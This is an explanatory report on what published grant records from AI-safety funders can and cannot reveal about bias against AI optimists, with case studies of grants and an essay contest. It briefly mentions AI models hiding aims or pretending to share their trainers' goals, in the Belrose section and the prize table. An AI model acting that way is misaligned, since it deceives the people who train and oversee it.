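# What public grant databases can and cannot show about funder bias against AI optimists

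## The charge of bias and what would count as bias

A small group of foundations and wealthy donors pays for much of the research on whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, founded and finance it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also gives heavily, as do the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) also lists the OpenAI Foundation and employees of the leading AI companies as funders. A safety-aligned funder is any grantmaker whose stated aims include reducing catastrophic risk from AI.

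Critics say that these funders give too little money to people who think the risk is small. The dispute now centers on lists of grants because several of the funders publish them, and grants are one of the few parts of a funder's work that outsiders can check. Each listing gives a recipient, a date and usually an amount. The lists leave out the proposals a funder turned down, which causes most of the difficulty in interpreting them.

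An AI optimist is someone who thinks catastrophe from loss of control over AI is unlikely, for whatever reason. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, who set up a website called AI Optimists, are examples. Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, reported in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that they put the risk of human extinction from future AI at 1% and called it "a tail risk worth considering".

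An AI risk sceptic is someone who doubts a premise of the case for catastrophe, for instance that very capable AI will arrive soon, or that its abilities will then increase sharply within months (a "fast takeoff"). Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptics in this sense. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as an ordinary technology and argue that, if they are right about this, drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse. They decline to put probabilities on their predictions, so a reader has to infer how optimistic they are. Sceptics and optimists overlap, but a person can doubt that powerful AI is near and still expect it to end badly when it comes, and another can expect it within a few years and think it will be easy to control.

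### The accusations

The forecaster Nuño Sempere put the complaint briefly while arguing with an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Sempere observed that the man worked in research communications, but that "there is nobody paid by the 'Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute'" to argue that the man was wrong. Sempere's joke was also an argument about selection. A small and able community has spent years building the case for danger, and no community has put the same effort into the case against, because people who find the idea absurd usually work on something else. A fair-minded newcomer will therefore find the arguments for danger better developed, whether or not they are correct.

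Sempere did not accuse anyone of turning down a good proposal. He is also not a clear-cut optimist. He put the chance of doom at about 10%, which most people would call unlikely but is ten times Pope and Belrose's figure. The MIRI employee replied that the worry had come before the money. MIRI began with the aim of building advanced AI as fast as possible, changed its mind, and lost its first big donor, Peter Thiel, once he found it too gloomy. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks MIRI worries because it is paid to, but it does not explain why opponents are missing.

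Robin Hanson, an economist and former adherent of effective altruism (a movement that asks donors to use evidence and reason to do the most good), made a similar point in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (2023). He said that plenty of people in technology disagree with the worriers but "don't have funding or organizations to make a counter-position". He called the funding for AI policy fellows and staff in Washington "overwhelmingly lopsided".

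Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, goes further and argues that donors built the field from above. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, she contends that the movement recruited people with appeals about global poverty and then steered them towards AI risk, where donations went largely to the movement's own members for their careers, new organisations and policy work. Her evidence is mostly quotations from the movement's forums, in which prominent members say that poverty is the better cause to present to the public. The quotations make the movement look less than candid, but we can learn little from them about how a grantmaker treats an applicant who disagrees with it.

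The narrower claim, that donors' money made the field the size it is, has support from elsewhere. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously, and that this created a pipeline of people into AI companies, universities, think tanks and government. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) also wrote in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* that claims of extinction are probably distorting the funding of AI research, but they cite a magazine essay for this rather than a count of grants.

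In November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used Weiss-Blatt's work to denounce a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks maintained that "propaganda money" had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. His charge rests on Weiss-Blatt's estimate that a handful of donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn, have put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. This is a different figure from the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025 alone, which covered all its causes, including global health. Sacks also pointed to polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought the benefits of AI outweigh its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides Open Philanthropy's grants in one of them, so the comparison doesn't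 show that the money caused the distrust. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears are about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the donors talk about.

Journalists have made a related charge about their own profession. In late 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* named the donors behind the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays the salaries of reporters it places in large newsrooms. The newspaper found that the fellows often wrote about AI safety and regulation. Tarbell replied that its donors have no say over coverage and that it chooses fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". Testing that reply would require knowing the views of the applicants Tarbell rejected, but the Washington Examiner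 looked only at the work of those it accepted.

Some of the accusers have interests of their own. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the "follow the money" story because they want AI left unregulated. He grants that the groups warning about AI are numerous and well funded, and that they deserve scrutiny too. His argument is a reason to check the accusers' figures carefully, but it does not show that the figures are wrong.

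Berger and Oehlsen answer for the funders in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. They say that Coefficient Giving supports a wide range of experts, including people who disagree with it and with each other. One of its staff has said that hundreds of its grantees dispute fundamental premises of its work on catastrophic risk. Berger and Oehlsen add that its AI safety work concentrates on the highest-stakes risks because they believe reducing those is the most important way it can help society benefit from AI.

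### Four claims in one word

Sacks, Hanson and Sempere make different complaints, and the funders' answer addresses some better than others. Someone who calls a funder biased may mean that optimists receive few of its grants, or that it is less likely to fund an optimist's proposal than an equally good one from somebody else. They may also mean that its mission rules out certain work whoever proposes it, or that people hide their doubts for fear of losing money. A funder could be biased in any one of these ways without being biased in the others.

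Testing whether optimists receive few grants requires finding out what each grantee thinks about AI risk and calculating the optimists' share. Open Philanthropy's own newsletter described Narayanan, the sceptic, as a grantee. That one counterexample refutes the claim that optimists receive no grants, but not the claim that they receive few. Judging whether their share is low also requires a comparison, which might be with the share of optimists among AI researchers in general or among people able and willing to do the kind of work the funder pays for. These comparisons could give very different answers.

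A low share of grants going to optimists is also weak evidence of how the funder chose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply for 100 grants and optimists receive 5 of them. If 50 of the applicants were optimists, the funder accepted 10% of them and 10% of everyone else. If 200 were optimists, it accepted 2.5% of them and nearly 12% of everyone else. The published list of grants would be the same in both cases, so a reader can't distinguish them without data on the applicant pool (everyone who asked for money, funded or not).

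Even a gap in success rates would not settle whether the funder treats equally good proposals unequally, since one group's proposals may be better than the other's. Testing that requires either the full set of applications, with quality scores from readers who did not know the applicants' views, or an experiment in which reviewers judge matched proposals that differ only in the view the applicant professes. A single rejection is very weak evidence of bias. Grantmakers decline most proposals, for reasons that range from a full budget to a poor match with the team, and many applicants worried about AI have usually received the same rejection letter as the optimist.

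Evidence is easier to find when a proposal is rejected because it falls outside the funder's mission. The funder's statements of purpose describe its scope, and its grants show how it applies that scope. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) states that the "vast majority" of the AI work the organisation funds is aimed at reducing catastrophic risk. If the funder also rejects work outside that aim, such as a study of chatbots and retail wages, when the applicant is worried about AI risk, then the applicant's opinion of that risk was not the reason. A critic may still think the mission is too narrow, but that is an objection to what donors choose to fund, and the natural remedy is other donors with other purposes.

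Self-censorship is the hardest of the four to detect. A researcher who keeps quiet about her doubts appears in a grant list as another worried grantee, or never applies and does not appear. Confidential surveys would help, as would comparing what people write under their own names with what they say anonymously. Several researchers in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* would speak only anonymously, some of them to avoid losing funding. This is evidence of fear, but it does not show that the fear was justified. Researchers can hide their doubts even when the funder would gladly have supported them anyway. Self-censorship also makes the count of optimists unreliable, because anyone who sorts grantees by their public statements will misclassify the silent doubters.

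### Mission fit and prejudice

If a funder accepted fewer women than men with equally good proposals, most people would readily call it unfair, because an applicant's sex doesn't affect what the project will achieve. An applicant's view on AI risk, however, can affect what they would do with the money, and a funder with a mission may properly consider it.

Suppose funders value a project at *p* × *r* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe without the project, *r* is the fraction of that probability the project would remove, and *L* is the size of the loss. A funder that puts *p* at 10% will value the same safety project ten times as highly as one that puts it at 1%. Two honest people who differ only about *p* will therefore rank projects differently, and an optimist may see folly or favouritism in grants that follow sensibly from the funder's own estimate.

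But the *p* in the formula is the funder's estimate, not the applicant's. The applicant's beliefs can matter only through *r*, for example if somebody who thinks the danger is imaginary would work on it half-heartedly or drift to another question. A grantmaker can reasonably wonder about this and look for an answer in the plan and the applicant's earlier work. Judging that a project would do little for the funder's aim is an assessment of mission fit, whereas marking it down for the applicant's opinion is prejudice if that opinion would not change the result.

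A funder would be prejudiced if it refused to fund an optimist's work on better tools for interpreting AI models because of the applicant's opinion, since the tools would work equally well for people who worry about AI and people who don't. The funder could fairly decline the same person's request for money to campaign against all safety rules for AI, just as a malaria charity can decline to fund a campaign against bed nets, and it would decline the same request from a pessimist. People who are optimistic about loss of control can still do work that fits the funder's mission. Berger and Oehlsen list the misuse of AI to design biological weapons among the dangers that concern them most, and a person can work on that with full conviction while believing that AI systems will stay under human control.

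The defence weakens when the proposal is to test the funder's premises. A malaria charity that refuses to fund a sound trial of whether nets still work, because the investigator doubts that they do, has put its belief ahead of its purpose. Safety-aligned funders have reason to take the comparison seriously, since some have admitted how little they knew. Berger and Oehlsen quote a colleague who wrote in 2020 that he could not tell whether tighter regulation would increase or reduce catastrophic risk, or whether speeding up AI development would help or harm. A funder that uncertain can gain a lot from a competent opponent. If it spends $100 million a year on the premise that AI is hard to control, a $1 million study with a one-in-twenty chance of showing that half the money is wasted would save it $2.5 million a year on average.

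Coefficient Giving accepts this reasoning at least in part. It ran a contest for essays that would influence its views on AI risk and gave the top prize to a Forecasting Research Institute paper that, according to Berger and Oehlsen, strongly challenged the funder's thinking. It has also funded groups that reached conflicting results on whether language models help people make biological weapons.

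The person who decides which challenges are competent usually works for the funder and shares its premises. That person will find many objections weak, sometimes only because they are unfamiliar. If Sempere is right about selection, the problem is worse. Optimists who have had little support for years may now have less developed proposals than their opponents, and a scrupulous reviewer will score those proposals lower. A comparison of equally good proposals would then find no prejudice, even though the funder still heard from too few people who think it is wrong. The funder could address this by setting aside money for work that tests its premises and by giving people who doubt those premises a share in judging applications.

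## What the grant databases contain and leave out

Anyone counting the optimists among a funder's grantees has to start with its grant records, which are the rows in its published list of grants. Most funders choose what each record includes, which grants to leave out and when to publish, and their rules differ considerably. US tax law requires some funders to disclose more.

### Coefficient Giving

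Until 2025 Open Philanthropy listed the grants for all its causes in one database. Each row had a title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. One row, for example, listed $3.6 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under the title "AI Trends and Impacts Research (2025)". Most grants also had a page with a short summary of the work. Open Philanthropy stopped writing these summaries in mid-2025. That November it became Coefficient Giving and gave each fund a separate list. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the "radical transparency" of the early years, when staff published notes on nearly every conversation with an expert, became impractical as the organisation grew.

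Under the current rules in *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, Coefficient Giving lists the "vast majority" of each fund's grants. In rare cases it withholds a grant because publication would threaten the grantee's safety or privacy or make the work much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal settings. Entries usually appear within a few months, or later if the grantee wants to announce the money first. Some entries combine several similar grants. Contracts, including those for public research, may or may not appear.

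Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, an older and fuller version, shows who made these decisions. The communications team drafted the text, and the grant investigator, the employee who had handled the grant, approved it. Grantees sometimes saw the draft, and they could ask Open Philanthropy to delay publication or not to publish. In 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped naming most individual recipients and removed some names from older pages. This makes optimists harder to count, because it is much easier to find out what one person thinks about AI risk than what an organisation thinks.

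The end of the summaries causes a similar problem for grants to large institutions. MIT employs people with a wide range of opinions about AI, and the title of its $3.6 million grant doesn't identify the researchers. Older summaries often identified them. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — Situational Awareness Research*, an online reference work's copy of one such entry, covers three grants to three host organisations. Only the summary shows that all three paid for research led by Owain Evans on whether AI models have situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what they are and of their circumstances. The entry also shows that recorded amounts can change. Its headline figure is $444,000, but the summary gives $408,971 and mentions an update in September 2025. Newer entries are good enough for counting grants and adding up a year's spending, but readers will often have to ask the recipient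 who leads a project.

Grouped entries also distort counts. Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers — Scholarship Support* contains a single entry for a set of scholarships. An analyst who counts rows would give all those students together the same weight as one professor.

Focus areas are an unreliable way to find AI grants. One page of Open Philanthropy's old database lists 25 grants, of which three, worth $4.6 million in total, are labelled "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Two more, worth $2.6 million in total, are for AI fellowships at an organisation called ERA and for the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, but they are labelled "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". An analyst who searched only for the AI label would miss more than a third of the money on that page that clearly went to AI work.

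As of August 2026, the two funds that make most of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants had public entries for 226 grants in 2025, totalling about $400 million. An outside estimate for 2026 is about $1 billion. Nobody outside the organisation knows how much it gave in unpublished AI grants. Subtracting the $400 million from its total giving doesn't give that amount, because the remainder went mostly to other causes.

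A modest amount of unpublished money can matter when the group being studied is small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that optimists received 3% of the published $400 million and that another $40 million went unpublished. Their share of the total could be anywhere from 2.7%, if they received none of the unpublished money, to 11.8%, if they received all of it. Both extremes are unlikely, but the unpublished grants are probably not a random sample. Coefficient Giving is more likely to leave grants for politically sensitive work unpublished, and an optimist who didn't want to be known for taking a safety funder's money could ask for privacy.

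### The smaller funds

The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects. Between 2017 and 2026 it made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. Its managers then decided to close it, partly because they thought they had better uses for their time. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, opened the Transformative AI Fund in its place.

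The EA Funds database gives the fund, the grantee, a short project summary and the amount. Before it existed, the managers published reports that explained why they had made each grant. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) covered 18 grants worth $982,469 and was often frank. One manager called a $100,000 grant for a part-time doctorate "quite marginal" and listed reasons why it might be a mistake. The same manager, discussing a master's degree in machine learning, wrote that he generally favoured applications in which "someone aligned wants funding to skill up". "Aligned" in these circles usually means sharing the funder's aims, so the remark is direct evidence that an applicant's outlook counted in decisions about training. That may be a fair judgement of mission fit, since the value of a training grant depends on what the student does afterwards, but a database row for the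 same grant would not show that the judgement had been made.

The reports had gaps and delays too. Grantees could opt out of them, and Bergal and colleagues described their own as "substantially delayed". EA Funds gave them up mainly because they took too much of the managers' time, and it hoped to add database entries soon after each payment. The Transformative AI Fund plans to keep the database and add quarterly reports, with the first due before the end of 2026. If the fund and a grantee agree to keep a grant private, the fund will leave it out of the database but include it in the reports' totals. Outsiders would then know how much money the database omits, which they don't know for Coefficient Giving. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* also says that donors who doubt that AI will be transformative or pose significant risks "should probably donate elsewhere". This makes the fund's premises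 plain, but it sets no rule for applicants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants mainly for Jaan Tallinn. Evaluators, called recommenders, estimate the value of funding each application, Tallinn decides how far to defer to each recommender, and software combines these inputs. Each row in SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives the donor, the organisation, the amount that each panel of recommenders proposed, the total, the charity that receives the money and the purpose. The purpose is almost always "General support", and no column gives the topic. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* therefore sorted 89 organisations by looking through their websites, and put 86% of the money under AI.

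SFF publishes its list before most of the money has moved, so the totals show what SFF intends to give, and some recommendations may never become grants. Of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended in 2025, about $9.7 million depended on the recipients raising money elsewhere. For example, $1,392,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000 total was a promise to match other donations dollar for dollar until the end of the year. Other totals understate the payment. The Center for AI Safety's total is $289,000, but it had already received an advance of $433,911 and could keep all of it.

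Unlike the other lists, SFF's rows contain evidence of disagreement among the people who judge applications. A group called PIBBSS received a recommendation of $1,014,000, of which the main panel proposed $12,000 and a panel concerned with freedom proposed the rest. SFF notes that its method favours projects that excite at least one recommender, and it marks with an asterisk any grant that a recommender wants to disown publicly. An AI optimist would need only one enthusiastic recommender to get some money, so long as Tallinn gave that recommender enough weight.

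The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes two other lists that are easy to misuse. Its *Initiative Committee* page lists gifts and grants that a committee made without applications, and these belong in any count of SFF's giving. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations beyond what Tallinn paid for, so an analyst should leave those out.

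Manifund, a platform founded in 2023, is the most open of these funders. It publishes everything, including proposals that nobody funds, and people with their own budgets (regrantors) decide independently, sometimes within days. In 2025 it made 234 grants, slightly more than the 226 on Coefficient Giving's public lists, but they totaled about $6 million, or 1.5% of the amount on those lists. If optimists did well on Manifund and badly at Coefficient Giving, a combined count of grants could make the field look balanced even though nearly all the money went to people who aren't optimists. A comparison therefore has to report shares of grants and shares of dollars separately.

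### Tax returns and funders without lists

US tax returns are useful because the funder has much less control over their contents. A private foundation must file a yearly return, Form 990-PF, listing the recipient, amount and purpose of each grant it paid. The return can therefore reveal a payment that the foundation's adviser left out of a public database. Public charities that make grants file a different return, which lists US organisations that received more than $5,000 but does not name individuals.

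The returns come out late, and the purposes listed in them are often as bland as SFF's. A foundation whose year ends in December can file as late as the following November, so the public may wait almost two years to learn of a grant paid in January. Coefficient Giving is a limited liability company and files neither return. Donors can also give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that makes grants on the donor's advice. The charity's return lists the grant but does not connect it to the donor.

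Some large funders publish even less about their grants. Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gave about $30 million. Together that is more than twice what SFF gave, but neither has a full public list of its grants. Outsiders have pieced together these figures from a staff member's post, a running total on a website and a job advertisement. Longview may direct around $350 million in 2026. If it does, the published lists will cover a smaller part of the field.

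### The same money in two lists

Adding funders' totals together can count the same money twice, because some funders regrant money they received from others. The money appears in the first funder's list as a grant to an organisation and in the second's as grants to the final recipients. Bergal and colleagues reported that the Long-Term Future Fund had received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF, equal to more than two thirds of the grants in their report. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to a sister fund for regranting, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*. Programmes can also overlap. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, SFF's $21.29 million for the second half of 2023 includes $9.62 million in grants organised by another programme, Lightspeed Grants.

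Shared funding can cause the same error without any regranting. Bergal and colleagues first listed $572,000 for a forecasting tournament on existential risk. They later cut the figure to $200,000 because another donor had paid the remaining $372,000. An analyst who used the original figure and added the other donor's payment would have counted $944,000 for a $572,000 project.

The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund will create more overlaps. Its managers are giving about a quarter of the remaining money to the Transformative AI Fund and distributing the rest mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new programme that Tallinn and Moskovitz also fund. The safest approach is to count only the last recorded payment, the one to the person or organisation that does the work, and to drop every grant to a regrantor whose own grants are in the data. This also makes a count of optimists more informative,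 because a payment to a regrantor doesn't show the views of the people the regrantor goes on to support.

### Recommending and paying

Open Philanthropy described its database as a list of grants and investments "we have recommended". The word "recommended" is exact, because for most of its history the organisation worked mainly as outside staff for Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, which made the final decision and paid. In late 2024 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, wrote that it also regularly advised more than 20 other philanthropists, each with their own preferences and restrictions. A project can therefore be missing from the database because Open Philanthropy thought it was weak, or because Open Philanthropy liked it but no donor would fund it.

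In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly giving, and it declined to enter others, including research on whether digital minds could matter morally. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-center work on AI policy, though he said the boundaries were fuzzy and that his team regularly recommended such work to other donors. A conservative group that doubted the danger from AI could therefore have missed out on Good Ventures' money because of the group's politics, whatever the adviser thought of its views on risk. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and was now open to funding work on digital minds, so whether these limits could explain a missing grant also depends on when the grant would have been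 made.

How much these limits matter depends on Good Ventures' share of the money. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and had lost some of his own funding from Open Philanthropy, told Muehlhauser that Good Ventures accounted for at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. If so, a project that Good Ventures wouldn't fund had little hope of finding money elsewhere. Muehlhauser replied that the figure was wrong, particularly for his own team. Habryka then offered to bet that Good Ventures' share for 2024 was above 90%, excluding grants that other donors would have made anyway. He accepted that the share might be much lower in AI governance and policy, where he had less information.

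Figures published a year later allow a rough check. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had directed more than $100 million from other donors in 2024. Habryka had put Good Ventures' yearly giving through Open Philanthropy at about $600 million, which would make Good Ventures' share of the total at most about 86%. If half of the other donors' money would have gone to the same places anyway, and that half is left out, the share rises to about 92%. Habryka could therefore have won his bet even though his original 95% looks too high. Money from other donors more than doubled in 2025, so the share has probably fallen since. The share for AI safety could be quite different, because these figures cover every cause and some of the largest joint projects were about lead poisoning and economic growth.

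An analyst would need all of the adviser's recommendations, including those that donors turned down, to judge whether the adviser is biased. If the question is whether optimists can get money at all, the analyst would look at the payments, regardless of who made the decision.

### Questions the records can answer

The lists are much better at showing where money went than why. An analyst can use them to calculate a reliable minimum for a funder's total after removing duplicates and separating promises from payments. They also show growth over time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributed about $2 million in its first round, in 2019, and expected to distribute nearly $35 million from its 2025 round. For 2026, it estimated between $20 million and $40 million.

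Analysts can also easily measure how concentrated the funding is. The ten largest recommendations in SFF's 2025 list account for about 38% of the money. The ranking depends on whether the analyst uses the column for the organisation or the one for the receiving charity, because small projects often receive their grants through a larger charity that handles their accounts. Lightcone Infrastructure ranks fifth by organisation, with $1.3 million, but first by receiving charity, with $2.5 million, because it also receives the money for four other projects.

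Readers can also check a claim about a named recipient. If a critic says that a funder has never supported a certain organisation, one dated entry refutes the claim. A missing entry proves much less. The organisation may never have applied, or the funder may have turned it down. It may also have received a grant that the funder kept private or listed under a host charity's name.

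## Optimists and sceptics who appear in the records

Open Philanthropy has given money to several people who dispute the case for AI catastrophe. These payments are evidence against the simplest charge of bias, that safety-aligned funders pay nobody who disagrees with them. They may also be evidence against subtler bias, depending on what the money was for and what the funder knew about the recipient when it decided.

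### Research grants

In June 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a three-year grant of $264,525 to the economist Robin Hanson, who later told Politico that people who disagree with the worriers lack funding. In July 2017 it raised the grant to $277,435 because George Mason University had increased its charge for releasing Hanson from teaching.

In *AI As Software Grant*, Hanson proposed to study a future in which human-level AI grows out of the steady accumulation of ordinary software and no single company or government controls it. He planned to draw on decades of experience with software to describe the economics of making and using it, then model what happens as that kind of software slowly takes over the economy. He said he had never before had support for his work on the future, including his years on a book about emulated human brains.

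Open Philanthropy knew that Robin Hanson was a sceptic. Its *Professor Robin Hanson, Associate Professor of Economics, George Mason University* (2016) summarises a conversation in April 2016 about his reasons for doubting a "hard takeoff", or fast takeoff. On the grant page, staff wrote that they did not think his scenario was necessarily the most likely, but they expected his data and analysis to be useful anyway and to give others a model for studying other scenarios. They thought his book was thoughtful, though they did not accept all of it. He already had an outline, and they were fairly confident that nobody else planned to fund the work. Their main worry was that they might later decide they could have foreseen that the scenario was very unlikely, which they called "a risk worth taking".

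The page's stated reasons show that the funder weighed Hanson's disagreement and paid him anyway. But one point in his favour was his particular interest in scenarios where AI transforms the world, which a sceptic who expected AI to change little could not have offered. The decision is also ten years old, so it is weak evidence of how Coefficient Giving treats applicants now.

In November 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger grant of $2,642,273 over four years to EleutherAI, a research group. The money was for Nora Belrose to study AI interpretability (how AI models work internally) and to hire researchers to help her. The entry gives no reasons for the grant beyond its focus area. Belrose is one of the two founders of AI Optimists, which raises the question of whether the funder knew her views.

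Belrose's best-known statement of her views probably came too late to matter. It was "AI is easy to control", an essay in which she and Quintin Pope put the risk of extinction at 1%. Byrnes described it as new when he replied to it on 1 December 2023. But Belrose (2023) had made a similar case on 16 September in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, where she argued on a forum for effective altruists that alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want) was going well. She wrote that researchers can read and change everything inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. Training adjusts the network's connections in whatever direction improves its performance. She concluded that training would almost surely weaken a secret plan to harm people, since such a plan doesn't help the model perform well.

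Open Philanthropy could have read that post before the listed award date. But that date doesn't show when the staff decided, and they could have settled on the grant before September. The record therefore shows that the funder paid a public optimist, but only the investigator's notes could show that it did so knowingly.

The grant supports work that is equally useful to people who are worried about AI and people who are not. A pessimist wants interpretability tools to catch a model hiding its aims, and Belrose's optimism rests partly on the belief that researchers can look inside models. She also wrote that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from fast takeoffs, and that a pause in AI research would make a fast takeoff more likely. A funder that disagreed with her about the size of the danger could still share much of her reasoning about how to reduce it.

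The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, is harder to classify. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to change each other's minds. The superforecasters finished far less worried about AI than the specialists. Open Philanthropy did not pay for the tournament, but in December 2022, two months after the tournament ended, it recommended two grants to FRI. The grants total $6,305,675 over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute* page, and are for work on forecasting as a tool to improve public policy and reduce existential risk.

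Good Ventures reports that FRI received another $150,000 in March 2023 to bring together forecasters who disagreed about the size of the risk from AI and find out which arguments divided them. This comes closest to the kind of grant that critics say is missing, because it paid people to examine one of the funder's own premises. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute General Support* lists two later grants totalling $10,080,000 over three years, partly for research on how to estimate existential risks.

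These grants total about $16.5 million, but Open Philanthropy listed only $150,000 of that under AI risk, so a search by that label would miss more than 99% of the money. Counting all of it as money for optimists would be a worse mistake, because FRI collects and tests other people's forecasts and takes no side as an institution.

Arvind Narayanan, the sceptic whom the funder's newsletter called a grantee, also belongs on the list. Recent cases like his are harder to find than old ones because the funder now names few individuals and no longer writes summaries. Under the present rules, the public entry for the EleutherAI grant might not mention Belrose.

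### Prizes for disagreement

Two safety-aligned funders have also offered money for arguments against their own views. The first was the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which announced prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million in September 2022. Nick Beckstead, who worked there, published the probabilities he wanted people to challenge. He put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any human job cheaply, arrived by 2070. An analysis that moved that figure to 7% or 35% would win $500,000, and bigger changes would earn more. He offered the same sum for moving his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2043 from 20% to 10% or 45%.

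Beckstead accepted that entrants might not trust the judges, who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on the field and might not want to admit a mistake, so he arranged for independent superforecasters to review some of the entries and identify anyone who should have won but did not. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, before the deadline. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that it was very unlikely to pay any prizes. The fund had offered more for one change of mind than Hanson received for three years' work, but an analyst working only from payments would not find the contest.

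Open Philanthropy ran a smaller version in 2023, partly to give people who had started essays for the Future Fund somewhere to send them. Open Philanthropy (2023) asked entrants to address one of two questions:

- What is the probability that someone develops AGI by 1 January 2043?
- If someone develops AGI by 2070, what is the probability that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe because it loses control of an AGI system?

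The judges were Open Philanthropy employees, who were kept anonymous so that entrants could not write for one person's tastes. Their own answers ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. A screening panel read the entries without the authors' names and removed any that were not in good faith. The judges then picked at least 24 finalists and six winners. They gave two thirds of the weight to whether an essay changed their beliefs and one third to whether it clarified the underlying ideas.

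The contest drew 135 submissions. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, listed six prizes worth $225,000 in all:

| Prize | Author | Essay |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | *AGI and the EMH* |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* |
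| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | *'Dissolving' AI Risk* |

Pope is an optimist by any reasonable standard, so both founders of AI Optimists benefited from Open Philanthropy's money in 2023. The other essays are weaker evidence of their authors' views. Halperin and his co-authors argued that financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years, which concerns when AI will arrive rather than whether people will control it. Wheaton argued against one route to catastrophe, in which a model pretends to share its trainers' aims. Cohen defended one way of training AI, but a person can think that method safe and still fear others. Readers disagreed about how low Bates's estimate was. One argued that the right summary of his figures was an average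 of 9.7%, well inside the judges' range.

Schukraft cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays and sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. He also said that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. When a reader remarked that the results suggested Open Philanthropy would now worry less, Schukraft replied that the winning essays had not moved the judges' views very much as a group. He added that the winners were unsurprisingly "more skeptical of AI risks than we are", because the contest had asked for the best challenges to the funder's outlook.

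That reply limits what anyone can conclude from the list of winners. If the contest was meant to find challenges, a sceptical set of winners shows that the judges followed the brief and could see merit in arguments they did not accept, something some of Open Philanthropy's critics would doubt. Some worried readers thought the judges had been too generous. Several said that others had already rebutted the essay on financial markets, and one dismissed the method behind Bates's paper as doomed.

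Scepticism did not guarantee a prize either. Ted Sanders entered an essay that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%, and it did not win. He noted with some disappointment that five of the six winning essays were about risk rather than timing. The EA Forum page *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* collects public posts connected with the contest, including some losing essays, Sanders's among them. The page is useful because outsiders rarely see unsuccessful applications. An analyst could sort the public entries by view and compare how each group did, but authors chose whether to post, so the public entries may not resemble the rest of the 135.

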